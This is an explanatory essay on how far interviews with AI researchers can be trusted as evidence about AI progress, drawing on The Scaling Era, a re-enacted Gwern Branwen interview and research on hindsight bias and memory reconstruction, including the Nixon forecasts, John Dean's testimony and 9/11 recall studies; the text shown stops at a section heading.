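# How reliable interviews with AI researchers are as evidence about AI progress

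## What an interview can and cannot be evidence for

A practitioner interview is a recorded conversation in which someone who builds or studies artificial intelligence (AI) systems answers questions about them. Since about 2020, such interviews, many of them on podcasts, have shaped much of what outsiders believe about how AI advanced and how fast it will continue to advance. This is partly because the big AI companies publish less than they did five years ago, as *Between Hype and History*, a spring 2026 review essay in American Affairs, points out. Their engineers and chief executives, however, still talk quite freely, sometimes for hours.

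One long interview answer can combine a memory of 2019, a report of what happened at work last week, a theory of why it happened and a guess about 2030. Each can go wrong in a different way and needs different evidence to test it.

### Scaling, benchmarks and timelines

Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as those inputs grow. A simple version looks like this:

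error = E + a / C^b

Here C is the computing power used in training and E is a floor that no amount of computing removes. Researchers estimate E, a and b from a series of smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%. OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known laws between 2020 and 2022. Since then, as Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* notes, people have stretched the term to cover the looser observation that bigger models tend to be more capable. The difference matters when reading interviews, because the error in the formula is usually error at predicting the next piece of text, and nobody can work out from that alone when a model will be able to run a company.

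A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Benchmark scores are hard to compare with human work, so the evaluation organisation METR reports a time horizon instead. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation in three steps. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, lasting from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time a task takes a human. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. At that level, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take an expert two hours. The measure depends on having long enough tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original ones took people eight hours or less.

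Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary a good deal.

### Four kinds of statement

The first kind is recollection. Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous writer who argued for scaling in 2020, when few people outside OpenAI understood it in detail. In August 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how his AGI timelines had changed over twenty years. Branwen recalled in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that between 2005 and 2010 he had put AGI "somewhere well past like 2050". He said his estimate then moved about two years earlier with each passing year, once the image-recognition systems DanNet and AlexNet had shown what neural networks could do.

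The arithmetic roughly works. A date in the 2050s, moved two years earlier in each of the twelve years after AlexNet appeared in 2012, ends up between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s, and Branwen was using 2028 as a planning date when he spoke. This is consistent with an accurate memory, but also with one he had rebuilt backwards from 2028. In what psychologists call memory reconstruction, people piece together a past event or belief at the moment of recall, partly from what they know now. Hindsight bias, the tendency to misremember one's own forecast as closer to the outcome than it was, has a similar effect. Telling an accurate memory from a rebuilt one requires a dated record from the year in question, such as a blog comment, a bet or an email.

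Researchers' observations of present work rely less on memory than their recollections do, but an interview still can't establish how much AI speeds that work up. In *AMA*, where Patel took listeners' questions at the launch of his book, one of his guests, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reported that software engineers were already telling people they were two times faster than the year before, or five times faster in programming languages new to them. Those figures are the engineers' own estimates, which Douglas was passing on second-hand. His account is decent evidence that engineers say this. Testing whether they are right requires giving developers comparable tasks, randomly assigning which ones they do with AI, and timing them.

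Interviewers also ask researchers for causal explanations. American Affairs quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as answering "we still don't know" when asked why scaling laws hold. His co-founder Jared Kaplan, a physicist, has an explanation, which Patel describes as a mathematical one about data manifolds. The rough idea is that real data fill only a small, lower-dimensional part of the space of all possible data, and a larger model can map that part more finely. Kaplan's standing in the field is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it isn't a test of the idea. If the idea is right, data with a simpler structure should give steeper scaling curves, and researchers can check this by training models on simple and complicated data.

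Interviews may be better evidence than published papers of how a discovery came about. Branwen thinks that papers leave out the trial and error and the luck behind ideas, so each researcher imagines that other labs work by deep insight. If he is right, a candid engineer could correct the published account in an interview. Checking both accounts against notebooks, code histories and logs of failed runs would show whether the engineer's was more accurate.

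The last kind of evidence is forecasts. According to Arena, Kaplan put the training run for AGI at 10^29 or 10^30 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). He expected the industry to reach that scale by 2030, and gave a ten to thirty percent chance that he was "just kind of nuts". In 2030, anyone with good estimates of computing power will be able to check whether the industry has reached that scale, but nobody can score the prediction that AGI takes a run of this size without knowing what Kaplan meant by AGI. Until then, one can at least compare his odds with those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. If they gave the same odds on the same day, Kaplan's inside knowledge probably wasn't adding much.

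### Who asks, and who controls the text

Most of these examples come from podcasts. The host picks the guests, who speak under their own names and know that colleagues, investors and rivals may be listening. Archival oral history is slower. An interviewer for a library or archive asks someone about events they took part in, often decades earlier, and deposits a transcript for historians.

In an anonymised research interview, a scholar asks several people similar questions and publishes the themes and some quotations without names. Readers can see how the scholar recruited the speakers, but they can't look up what a particular speaker has said before. They know even less about an anonymous press source, because only the reporter and perhaps an editor know who is talking. Such a source may reveal something an employer would never allow, or may be acting on a grudge. In a staff survey, a company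 asks its employees a list of questions and counts the answers. This produces percentages, but it is hardly an interview, because nobody can ask follow-up questions such as "what do you mean by faster?"

All of these are open to selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people who speak differ from those left out.

### *The Scaling Era*

*The Scaling Era* (Patel, 2025), written with Gavin Leech, is an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025 drawn from Patel's podcast. Its roughly twenty speakers include the heads of Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A few come from outside the companies, among them the economist Tyler Cowen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

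Patel and Leech selected fragments from more than a hundred hours of conversation and sorted them by subject into eight chapters, with about a dozen fragments in each. They cleaned up the speech a little, though many sentences still run on or restart. At the launch, Patel spoke of choosing "the best, most insightful snippets". This is a sensible way to make a readable book, but it probably favours crisp answers over long, qualified ones.

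The book has two interviews that Patel had not released before. Patel and the publisher both name Kaplan's as one of them, but in a November 2025 note on Goodreads, Leech named John Schulman's instead. This is most likely a minor slip, but Leech co-wrote the book and was describing its contents within a year of publication.

The final chapter collects the guests' answers on when AGI will arrive, which range from 2025 to 2040, though some guests declined to give a date. The answers are less comparable than American Affairs suggests when it welcomes the chapter as the one place where readers can compare all the speakers directly. Patel and Leech concede in a footnote, which Arena quotes, that "each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI". Suppose one guest means software that can do most office jobs and another means a machine that outthinks every living scientist. Both could answer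 2030 while expecting completely different futures, and they could agree about the future even if one answered 2027 and the other 2035. The fifteen-year spread therefore mixes disagreement about AI with disagreement about what "AGI" means, and readers can't separate the two without going back to the full interviews.

Oral historians have traditionally interviewed people whom the archives ignore, as Studs Terkel did with steelworkers and Alessandro Portelli with coal miners. Chief executives have press offices, so the value of an oral history of powerful people is less obvious. An essay in American Affairs nevertheless makes a reasonable case for Patel's oral history. Outsiders have recorded the industry's thinking poorly. Patel has a computer science degree, has never worked for an AI company, and asks about ideas more than careers, so his guests think aloud. The essay also treats their disagreements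 as a sign of something other than hype, since hype would sound more uniform.

That last argument holds up better for the dates than for what the guests mostly share, a belief that AI will matter enormously. The same essay lists Yann LeCun, who thinks that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are a dead end, and Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will hit fundamental limits, as missing from the book. This leaves François Chollet, who created the reasoning test ARC-AGI, as the main dissenter. American Affairs calls the book "a community talking to itself", which seems more accurate than Arena's claim that Patel presents the full spectrum of opinion. Patel was not trying to draw a representative sample. He explained at the launch that his main test for a guest is whether he wants to spend one to two weeks reading everything that person has written.

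Goodreads readers were blunter about hype, and one of them, Mindaugas Mozūras, checked a source. Patel and Leech write that language models complete 50 percent of code characters at Google. Mozūras found a line from Google that also mentioned a 37 percent acceptance rate, and he accused them of exaggerating. Leech replied that Google's sentence was unclear but that its graph supported the 50 percent figure, whereas Mozūras's reading would imply about 18 percent. Whoever is right, both men argued from Google's document, which is the appropriate evidence for a dispute like this.

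Leech described the words "oral history" in the title as a "protective amulet", an admission that a printed book about AI was bound to date. In one respect the book is better than that label suggests, because interviewers usually collect oral history long after the events. Another Goodreads reader contrasted the book with a podcast on the early commercial internet, whose interviews took place many years later. Patel's podcast started in mid-2020 and had little to do with AI at first. Its run of interviews with famous AI figures began a few months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the book's material stops in November 2024. The book therefore consists mainly of memories for the first years it covers and of beliefs recorded at the time for the last two.

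Such statements become more valuable with age. A contemporaneous record is a document, score or forecast that was made at the time it concerns and has not been altered since. A guest's guess in 2023 about the year 2030 is weak evidence about 2030, but by then it will be very good evidence of what the guest believed in 2023, better than the guest's own memory. The relevant date is when the interview was recorded, which can be a year or two before the book's date.

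### A re-enacted interview

An interview's value as evidence also depends on how much it was edited before publication. Branwen agreed to his interview on condition that no audio or video of him was released. After they had talked in person for several hours, Branwen writes, he and Patel prepared a transcript, rearranging some of the questions, removing padding and adding links. Patel still wanted a video. Attempts with voice actors and synthetic voices failed, so he re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, and then replaced Painter on screen with an avatar. Quite a few viewers mistook Painter's voice for an AI's and complained that it sounded robotic.

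Patel tells viewers at the start that neither the voice nor the face is Branwen's. Any confidence or doubt they hear in the delivery is Painter's. The order of the questions also changed, so readers can't tell from the published version whether a remark came up unprompted or followed from something Patel had just suggested. The text on Branwen's own site includes later additions in square brackets, one of which begins "An example I'd give now is". A historian who wants to know what he thought in August 2024 has to leave those out. But the claims themselves may be more reliable than they were on the raw recording, because Branwen had the chance to correct them.

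Few podcasts go this far, but most published interviews have been edited somewhat, so it is worth finding the earliest version of an important statement.

### How far a statement should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks AI progress is as likely to be slowing down as not, and an insider then says that it is not slowing. How much this should change the listener's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the insider would say this if it were true, divided by the probability that they would say it if it were false. Say that insiders would make this statement 90% of the time if progress were holding up, and 60% of the time if it weren't, out of loyalty, optimism or financial interest. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the even odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives 1.5 to 1, so the statement raises the probability that progress is holding up from 50% to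 only 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

Suppose an insider admits that progress is slowing, which is a statement against their interest. Perhaps 30% of insiders would admit this if it were true, and only 5% would say it if it were false. The admission is then six times as likely if progress is slowing, which raises belief in a slowdown from 50% to 86%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent and leave room for insiders who decline to answer, whose silence also carries some information.

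| The insider's answer | Chance if progress is slowing | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is not slowing" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 against a slowdown | 60% that it is not slowing |
| "It is slowing" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 for a slowdown | 86% that it is slowing |
| Declines to answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 for a slowdown | 67% that it is slowing |

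Interviewing more people adds less evidence when they rely on the same sources. Suppose five insiders all say that progress isn't slowing, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If each of them would have gone wrong independently of the others, the combined ratio is about 7.6, which raises belief from 50% to 88%. But if all five are repeating what they saw on the same chart, the second to fifth add nothing, and belief should rise only to 60%. Real cases fall somewhere in between.

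In AI they may fall fairly close to the lower figure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting and reposting a single chart of time horizons, which a Google DeepMind engineer called "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously. Branwen described his planning date as "the Anthropic timeline of 2028", so his date and Anthropic's are not two independent estimates. The interviewer isn't independent either. Patel told Douglas and a second Anthropic researcher, Trenton Bricken, that much of what goes into the podcast comes from a group chat with them and a few others. Bricken answered that he benefits in the same way and that it's "all regurgitation in one way or another".

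If five researchers base their views on the same chart, examining its measurements makes more sense than interviewing a sixth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows a clear acceleration on several measures of AI ability, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) in 2024. It also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Someone who has read it learns very little more when an insider says progress isn't slowing, because the insider may well have read it too. But the insider could tell them a lot about a model the company hasn't released, or a large training run that failed and was never written up.

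## Experiments on how people remember their own predictions

Nobody can tell whether Gwern Branwen remembers his old AGI timelines accurately without a dated record of them. Psychologists avoid this problem by recording people's forecasts, waiting for the outcome, and then asking them what they had forecast. In a simpler design that doesn't involve memory, they compare people who know how an event ended with people who don't.

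### Judging an event with and without the ending

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, and each of these groups was given a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the passage.

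| Ending | Average estimate, no ending given | Average estimate by students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four groups had read a false report, but it still raised their estimates of how likely the reported ending had been. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, each with roughly 80 to 100 students, covering four events in total. Reporting an ending raised the average probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

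Some of that increase could be sensible, because a student who reads that the Gurkhas won has learned something about fighting in mountains. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who didn't know any ending, and those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

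The endings also changed which facts the students thought important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. The same thing could easily happen when AI researchers explain the past. A researcher who knows that scaling worked may sincerely regard one early result as the obvious clue, although at the time it was one of a dozen conflicting results.

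Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which tested 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and pooling all their comparisons gave only d = 0.12. In the other failure, Pinto (2024) also examined symptoms of depression and described the result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two studies may share data.

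Chen and colleagues had more success replicating a related 1977 experiment on how predictable scientific results seem. They found d = 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias is probably real, because many other experiments have found it. But 0.12 and 0.60 are far apart for what should be the same experiment, so one fixed correction is unlikely to suit every group of people.

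### Recalling one's own forecast

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) is the study closest to an interview about old predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972, the researchers asked Israeli students to put probabilities on fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, without mentioning that they would ask again. Some time after the trip, the same students wrote down the probabilities they had given or, if they couldn't remember, the ones they would have given. They then marked which events they believed had happened.

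About half the students missed the second session, though some later answered by post. According to a retelling for intelligence analysts by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people took part.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted how many of each student's recalled probabilities had moved towards the outcome and how many had moved away from it. About two-thirds of the students leaned towards the outcome, compared with about half if the errors were random. The share was about three-quarters for events that students believed had happened, but only 57%, which could be chance, for events they believed hadn't happened.

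The bias seems to have become more common with time. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students showed it after two weeks and 84% after a reported three to six months (the paper's dates imply nearly eight months for the last group). The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best.

These percentages count the people whose memories moved, but they leave out how far. A shift index measures the distance:

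shift = (recalled − original) / (outcome − original)

The outcome is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a researcher gave an event a 20% chance and, after it happens, recalls having given it 35%. The index is (35 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.19, so the remembered forecast has moved about a fifth of the way to the outcome. Perfect recall scores 0, and a memory of having been certain of the actual outcome scores 1. When the original forecast was close to the outcome, a small memory error can produce a large score. For example, someone who gave 95% to an event that happened and recalls 90% scores −1.

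The Nixon students' memories may have shifted by much more than 0.19. For events they believed had happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted the line recalled = 54 + 0.37 × original. On that line, a 20% forecast would be recalled as 61%, a shift of 0.52 of the distance to 100%. This figure is rough because the line was fitted to median answers, some of which came from five or fewer judgments.

The students forgot not only their forecasts but also how often they had been surprised. They reported that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they reported that hardly any had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this could interfere with learning. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to prepare for 50% events in future, and then be surprised by the next event that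 seems 30% likely.

Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022) used the same design in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*. In the summer of 2020, they asked people in Canada and the United States to estimate future case and death counts in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, they showed participants the actual figures and asked them to recall their original estimates. Among the 175 people they analysed, the recalled estimates were closer to the truth than the originals by 0.60 standard deviations of the individual changes.

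The researchers had planned to withhold half of the outcomes as a comparison, but a programming error revealed them all. Some of the improvement could therefore come from ordinary forgetting. A person who had guessed an absurdly high number and forgotten it would probably write down a lower one, which would usually be closer to the truth whether or not they had seen the answer.

### Why a small average bias matters to a historian

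*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean effect of d = .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42. The two results are close, since an r of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35 when the groups are equal in size.

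With d = .39, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing made no difference. Historians often want to know who saw something coming, and even a small shift in everyone's memory can change that answer a lot.

Suppose that in 2018 one AI researcher in ten thought scaling would probably keep working. If estimates follow a bell curve and every researcher remembers theirs as 0.39 standard deviations higher than it was, about 19% will now remember having thought so. Nearly half of the people who remember being right would be mistaken. Interviewing more researchers wouldn't help, because errors that all go in the same direction don't average out.

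The true figure for AI researchers could be smaller or larger than .39. Guilbault and colleagues found weaker effects for real events than for almanac questions (such as the height of a building), and weaker effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Both findings suggest a smaller bias in memories of AI. But Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, report that the bias grows with the time between an event and the judgment, and interviewees often look back several years.

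### Three claims that sound alike

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering what one predicted, as when a researcher who gave an event a 20% chance later says, "I gave it 35%." Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen ("With that much computing power, it was bound to work"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it ("I could see it coming"). People mix these in conversation, but a dated forecast can directly test only a claim about what they predicted.

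The components don't always occur together. Participants in the Giroux study remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been, yet rated the pandemic as hard to foresee. The size of a participant's memory shift did not correlate significantly with changes in their ratings of foreseeability or inevitability. So a researcher who says that nobody saw language models coming may still misremember their own forecasts.

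Surprise can weaken the bias or even reverse it, apparently because people remember being surprised. In two of the Nixon comparisons, which used the same group of students, about 60% of those who shifted recalled giving *higher* probabilities than they had to events that didn't happen. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that the trips had produced less than many observers expected, and that the students may have remembered being surprised by this. But Roese and Vohs point out that surprise can also strengthen the bias if people find a neat explanation for what surprised them. A researcher who was astonished by a model in 2020 and has since learned a neat theory of why it worked may therefore remember their earlier expectations less accurately than one who is still puzzled.

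Self-interest also affects whether people say an outcome was foreseeable. People who had some control over a bad outcome tend to call it unforeseeable, which spares them blame, while bystanders tend to claim they knew it would happen. When Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. By the same logic, the head of a lab that neglected language models has a reason to say nobody could have foreseen their success, and a commentator has a reason to say it was obvious.

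### Whether experts remember better

Findings differ on whether people remember forecasts better when they know the subject well. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task affected the size of the bias, and that experts in their sample showed less of it. The 2004 meta-analysis used a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation between expertise and the bias, according to Roese and Vohs.

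A baseball experiment suggests a reason for the disagreement. Skilled players and novices swung real bats at simulated pitches, predicted where each ball would land, saw where it went, and then marked their prediction again. The skilled players' memories shifted less. Batters find out within seconds whether a prediction was right, and Roese and Vohs think expertise helps mainly where feedback is frequent and clear, as it is for weather forecasters and chess players but much less so for stockbrokers and political experts.

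For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and later asked them what they had predicted. They "routinely misremembered" the probabilities they had assigned, according to Louis Menand's New Yorker review, *Everybody's an Expert*. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that many claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, had less biased memories than those who organise the world around one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs.

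Tetlock's study is better evidence about AI interviews than experiments on students, because his experts were professionals recalling real forecasts in their own field. The difference between hedgehogs and foxes is a particular worry for podcasts, because a guest with one strong thesis about scaling makes for a lively conversation, and a host may well end up with a higher proportion of hedgehogs than the field has.

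AI researchers can predict a model's error before a training run and learn the actual error weeks later, but someone who predicts AGI in 2040 may wait many years for the outcome. If Roese and Vohs are right about feedback, researchers should remember their predictions about training runs better than their timelines.

### Recalling opinions that have since changed

People's memories of their own AGI timelines can shift towards their present opinions, even though AGI hasn't arrived and there is no known outcome to influence those memories. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on high-school students' views about bussing pupils to integrate schools. They recorded the students' opinions and, some days later, put the students into discussion groups in which a collaborator argued persuasively for the other side. Many students changed their minds.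 They then recalled their original answers as being close to their new opinions, even though the researchers had said they would check the students' recollections against the originals.

People can also remember the past as more different from the present than it was. In a 1989 review, the psychologist Michael Ross argued that people start from what they think now and adjust if they believe they have probably changed. Those who assume they haven't changed recall a past too much like the present, while those who expect a change can remember one that didn't happen. Ross and Michael Conway had found that students who took a study-skills course of little real benefit recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

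A researcher who says "I was a total sceptic until I saw GPT-3" (OpenAI's 2020 language model) may have been only a mild sceptic. In that case, correcting the memory for hindsight bias would make it less accurate, because the usual correction moves remembered views further from current ones.

It is hard to guess in which direction Branwen's memory might be wrong. If in 2005 he expected AGI in 2060, and his memory has since moved 0.19 of the way towards his planning date of 2028, he would now recall about 2054. But he also described his estimate as moving steadily earlier, and someone who thinks he has updated a lot might remember his starting date as later than it was. Either error would fit his recollection of "well past" 2050.

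People may also misdate their changes of mind. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched a sequence of events lasting less than a minute and kept estimating the chance of a particular ending. Afterwards they remembered the pattern of their growing confidence quite well, but placed each increase too early. A researcher who became convinced in 2020 could easily make the same error and say "I was convinced by 2018", though this experiment doesn't show that people misdate changes of mind by years.

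People can misremember a prediction even if they never learn how it turned out. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* cites a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, in which people's recalled judgments also shifted after they learned facts about other items in the same domain. A researcher who once made a forecast about robots might therefore misremember it after watching ten years of progress in language models.

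### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, are slightly more positive about other remedies, but they note that a sizeable reduction usually takes great effort.

The most promising way to reduce hindsight bias is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study, physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias than the others, but still some. Roese and Vohs call this approach consistently effective. Guilbault and colleagues, however, found that the bias was no smaller on average in studies that tried to reduce it. Both conclusions can be right if the average includes many methods that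 failed, such as warnings.

Roese and Vohs recommend thinking of two or three alternative outcomes at most, because people who struggle to think of a tenth take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. An interviewer could ask, "What else looked promising in 2018, and why?" before asking whether the guest had expected scaling to work.

Where a written forecast exists, it is simpler to consult and more reliable than the researcher's memory of it. Making a forecast doesn't ensure that people remember it accurately. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had never made predictions about Nixon's trips what they would have predicted, and found about as much bias as among those who had made predictions. According to Roese and Vohs, people remember an estimate better if they thought it through carefully when they made it. A researcher who wrote a long memo defending a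 forecast of 20% is therefore a more reliable source on that forecast than one who only mentioned the number over lunch.

Asking researchers what they remember predicting works best before showing them the document that records the prediction, because the interview then contains both and anyone can calculate the difference between them. This works only if the document is specific enough. A researcher who called scaling "promising" in an old email might have meant a 30% or an 80% chance, and their interpretation of the word today is open to the same bias as any other memory.

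### From students to AI researchers

After an event happened, the Nixon students and Tetlock's political experts both tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had. The direction of this error is the finding that applies most safely to AI researchers. If a researcher says "I always thought scaling would work", the claim deserves less weight for this reason, even if the researcher is sincere. The size of this adjustment is much less certain, because the longest gap in the Nixon study was about eight months, and AI researchers often talk about what they believed five or ten years ago.

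At least one study has tested how people remember their opinions over a comparable period. The political scientist Gregory Markus compared Americans' political attitudes in 1973 with what the same people recalled of them in 1982. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their 1982 attitudes than to what they had said in 1973. This suggests that nine years is long enough for present opinions to dominate memories of past ones. The result may not apply to AI researchers' opinions about AI, because the survey was about politics and few respondents had built careers on their political opinions.

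Well-known AI researchers often tell the same stories on stage, to journalists and to new colleagues. Repetition might preserve an early and fairly accurate version of a story, or people might embellish it slightly each time they tell it. No published experiment seems to have tested this with AI researchers, or compared their forecasts with what they remember of those forecasts five to ten years later. The comparison wouldn't be difficult, because surveys have collected numerical AI timelines from researchers since at least 2016. Someone could ask the same people to recall their answers, then show them the original forms.

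## Recollections checked against documents in history and science

Outside the laboratory, people rarely record what they will later be asked to remember. Sometimes, though, a recollection can be checked against a tape, a questionnaire or an old manuscript. These cases often involve longer gaps between event and recollection, and higher stakes, than the experiments do. One of them, a series of interviews with the founders of quantum physics, is about the closest historical parallel to an oral history of AI.

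The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the classic demonstration of memory reconstruction in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He gave English readers a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and asked them to write it out again after minutes, weeks or years. Their versions became shorter and more English. Canoes turned into boats, and the ghosts, which had puzzled the readers, tended to drop out. Bartlett concluded that people fill the gaps between the details they remember with a general sense of how such things go, which he called a schema. They aren't lying, and they usually can't tell which details they have supplied.

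### John Dean and the White House tapes

In June 1973 John Dean, until recently President Nixon's lawyer, testified to a Senate committee about the White House's attempt to hide its part in the Watergate break-in at the Democratic Party's offices. His opening statement ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two of the meetings Dean had described.

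The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before Dean testified. Dean recalled that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, had kept him posted, and praised Dean for containing the case. Dean said he replied that others had done harder things, and warned that the cover-up might one day unravel. According to the transcript, neither man said any of this when the meeting opened. Nixon did compliment Dean later, in a striking phrase about putting his fingers in leaks, but Dean didn't remember it. Dean also assured Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down", rather than warning him. Neisser thinks Dean was describing the meeting as he wished it had gone.

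Dean did much better with the first hour of a meeting on 21 March 1973. He had prepared a report for Nixon, including a line about a cancer growing close to the presidency, and he later recalled its gist accurately. Haldeman then joined them for another 45 minutes, of which Dean remembered almost nothing. At this meeting Nixon said repeatedly that he could find a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered the remark vividly, down to Nixon rolling back his chair, but he placed it on 13 March, and the transcript for that day contains nothing like it.

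Yet Dean was right about the most important facts: there was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay for silence. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like these, which feel like a single episode but stand for a series of similar ones. If an AI researcher recalls a colleague saying "just make it bigger" over lunch in 2018, that is decent evidence that people in the lab talked this way, but much weaker evidence that the remark was made at lunch or in 2018.

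Neisser could check only two conversations, and he guessed that Dean's ambition made his memory worse than most people's. But there is some evidence that ordinary people misremember in similar ways. In *Autobiographical misremembering: John Dean is not alone*, survey respondents identified public events and names going back to the 1930s, and some of their errors looked like reconstructions around a theme. Identifying a name, however, is a rather different task from recalling a conversation.

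### Hearing the news on 11 September 2001

Most people have less reason than Dean to flatter themselves when they remember how they heard a piece of news. *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) reports surveys of Americans that began about a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The researchers asked people how they had heard the news, where they were, what they were doing then and just before, how they felt, and whom they first spoke to. They repeated the questions in August 2002, 2004 and 2011. Of the 2,117 people who returned the first survey, 202 completed all four.

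After eleven months, 63% of these people's answers matched what they had originally written. The figure was 56% in 2004 and about 60% in 2011, a rise that could be due to chance. Most of the decline in consistency therefore came in the first year, with little change over the next nine. This suggests that the recency of 2020 is a weak reason to expect AI researchers to remember it well.

People did worst when recalling how they had felt. Leaving that question out raises the 2011 figure to 65%, which implies that they matched their original account of their feelings only about a third of the time. Interviewers often ask researchers how they felt when they first saw a new model, and the answer may be one of the less reliable parts of the interview.

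Hardly anyone said they had forgotten. In 2011, all but one of the 202 people answered at least five of the six questions, and their confidence averaged more than 4 out of 5. More confident people were not noticeably more consistent (the correlation was .07). People also tended to repeat their mistakes. One respondent first reported hearing the news from the *Today* show, but in all three later surveys said they heard it from a girl who came into their dorm room. About 43% of the mismatches in 2011 repeated a mismatch from 2004. A researcher who tells the same story on five podcasts may therefore be repeating the same mistake each time.

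Some of this may apply only to shocking news. In *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, 54 Duke University students recorded how they had heard about the September 11 attacks and described an everyday event from the same period. Over the following weeks and months, both memories became less consistent at the same rate, but the students lost confidence only in the everyday one. If researchers remember the arrival of a famous model as a shock, they may be more confident in that memory than in their memory of an ordinary week's work, without remembering it any better.

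Hirst and colleagues compared people's later answers with their own first reports instead of a recording, so a few of the "errors" could be corrections. It seems unlikely that many were, since people wrote the first reports within days of the event.

### What the founders of quantum physics could not tell Thomas Kuhn

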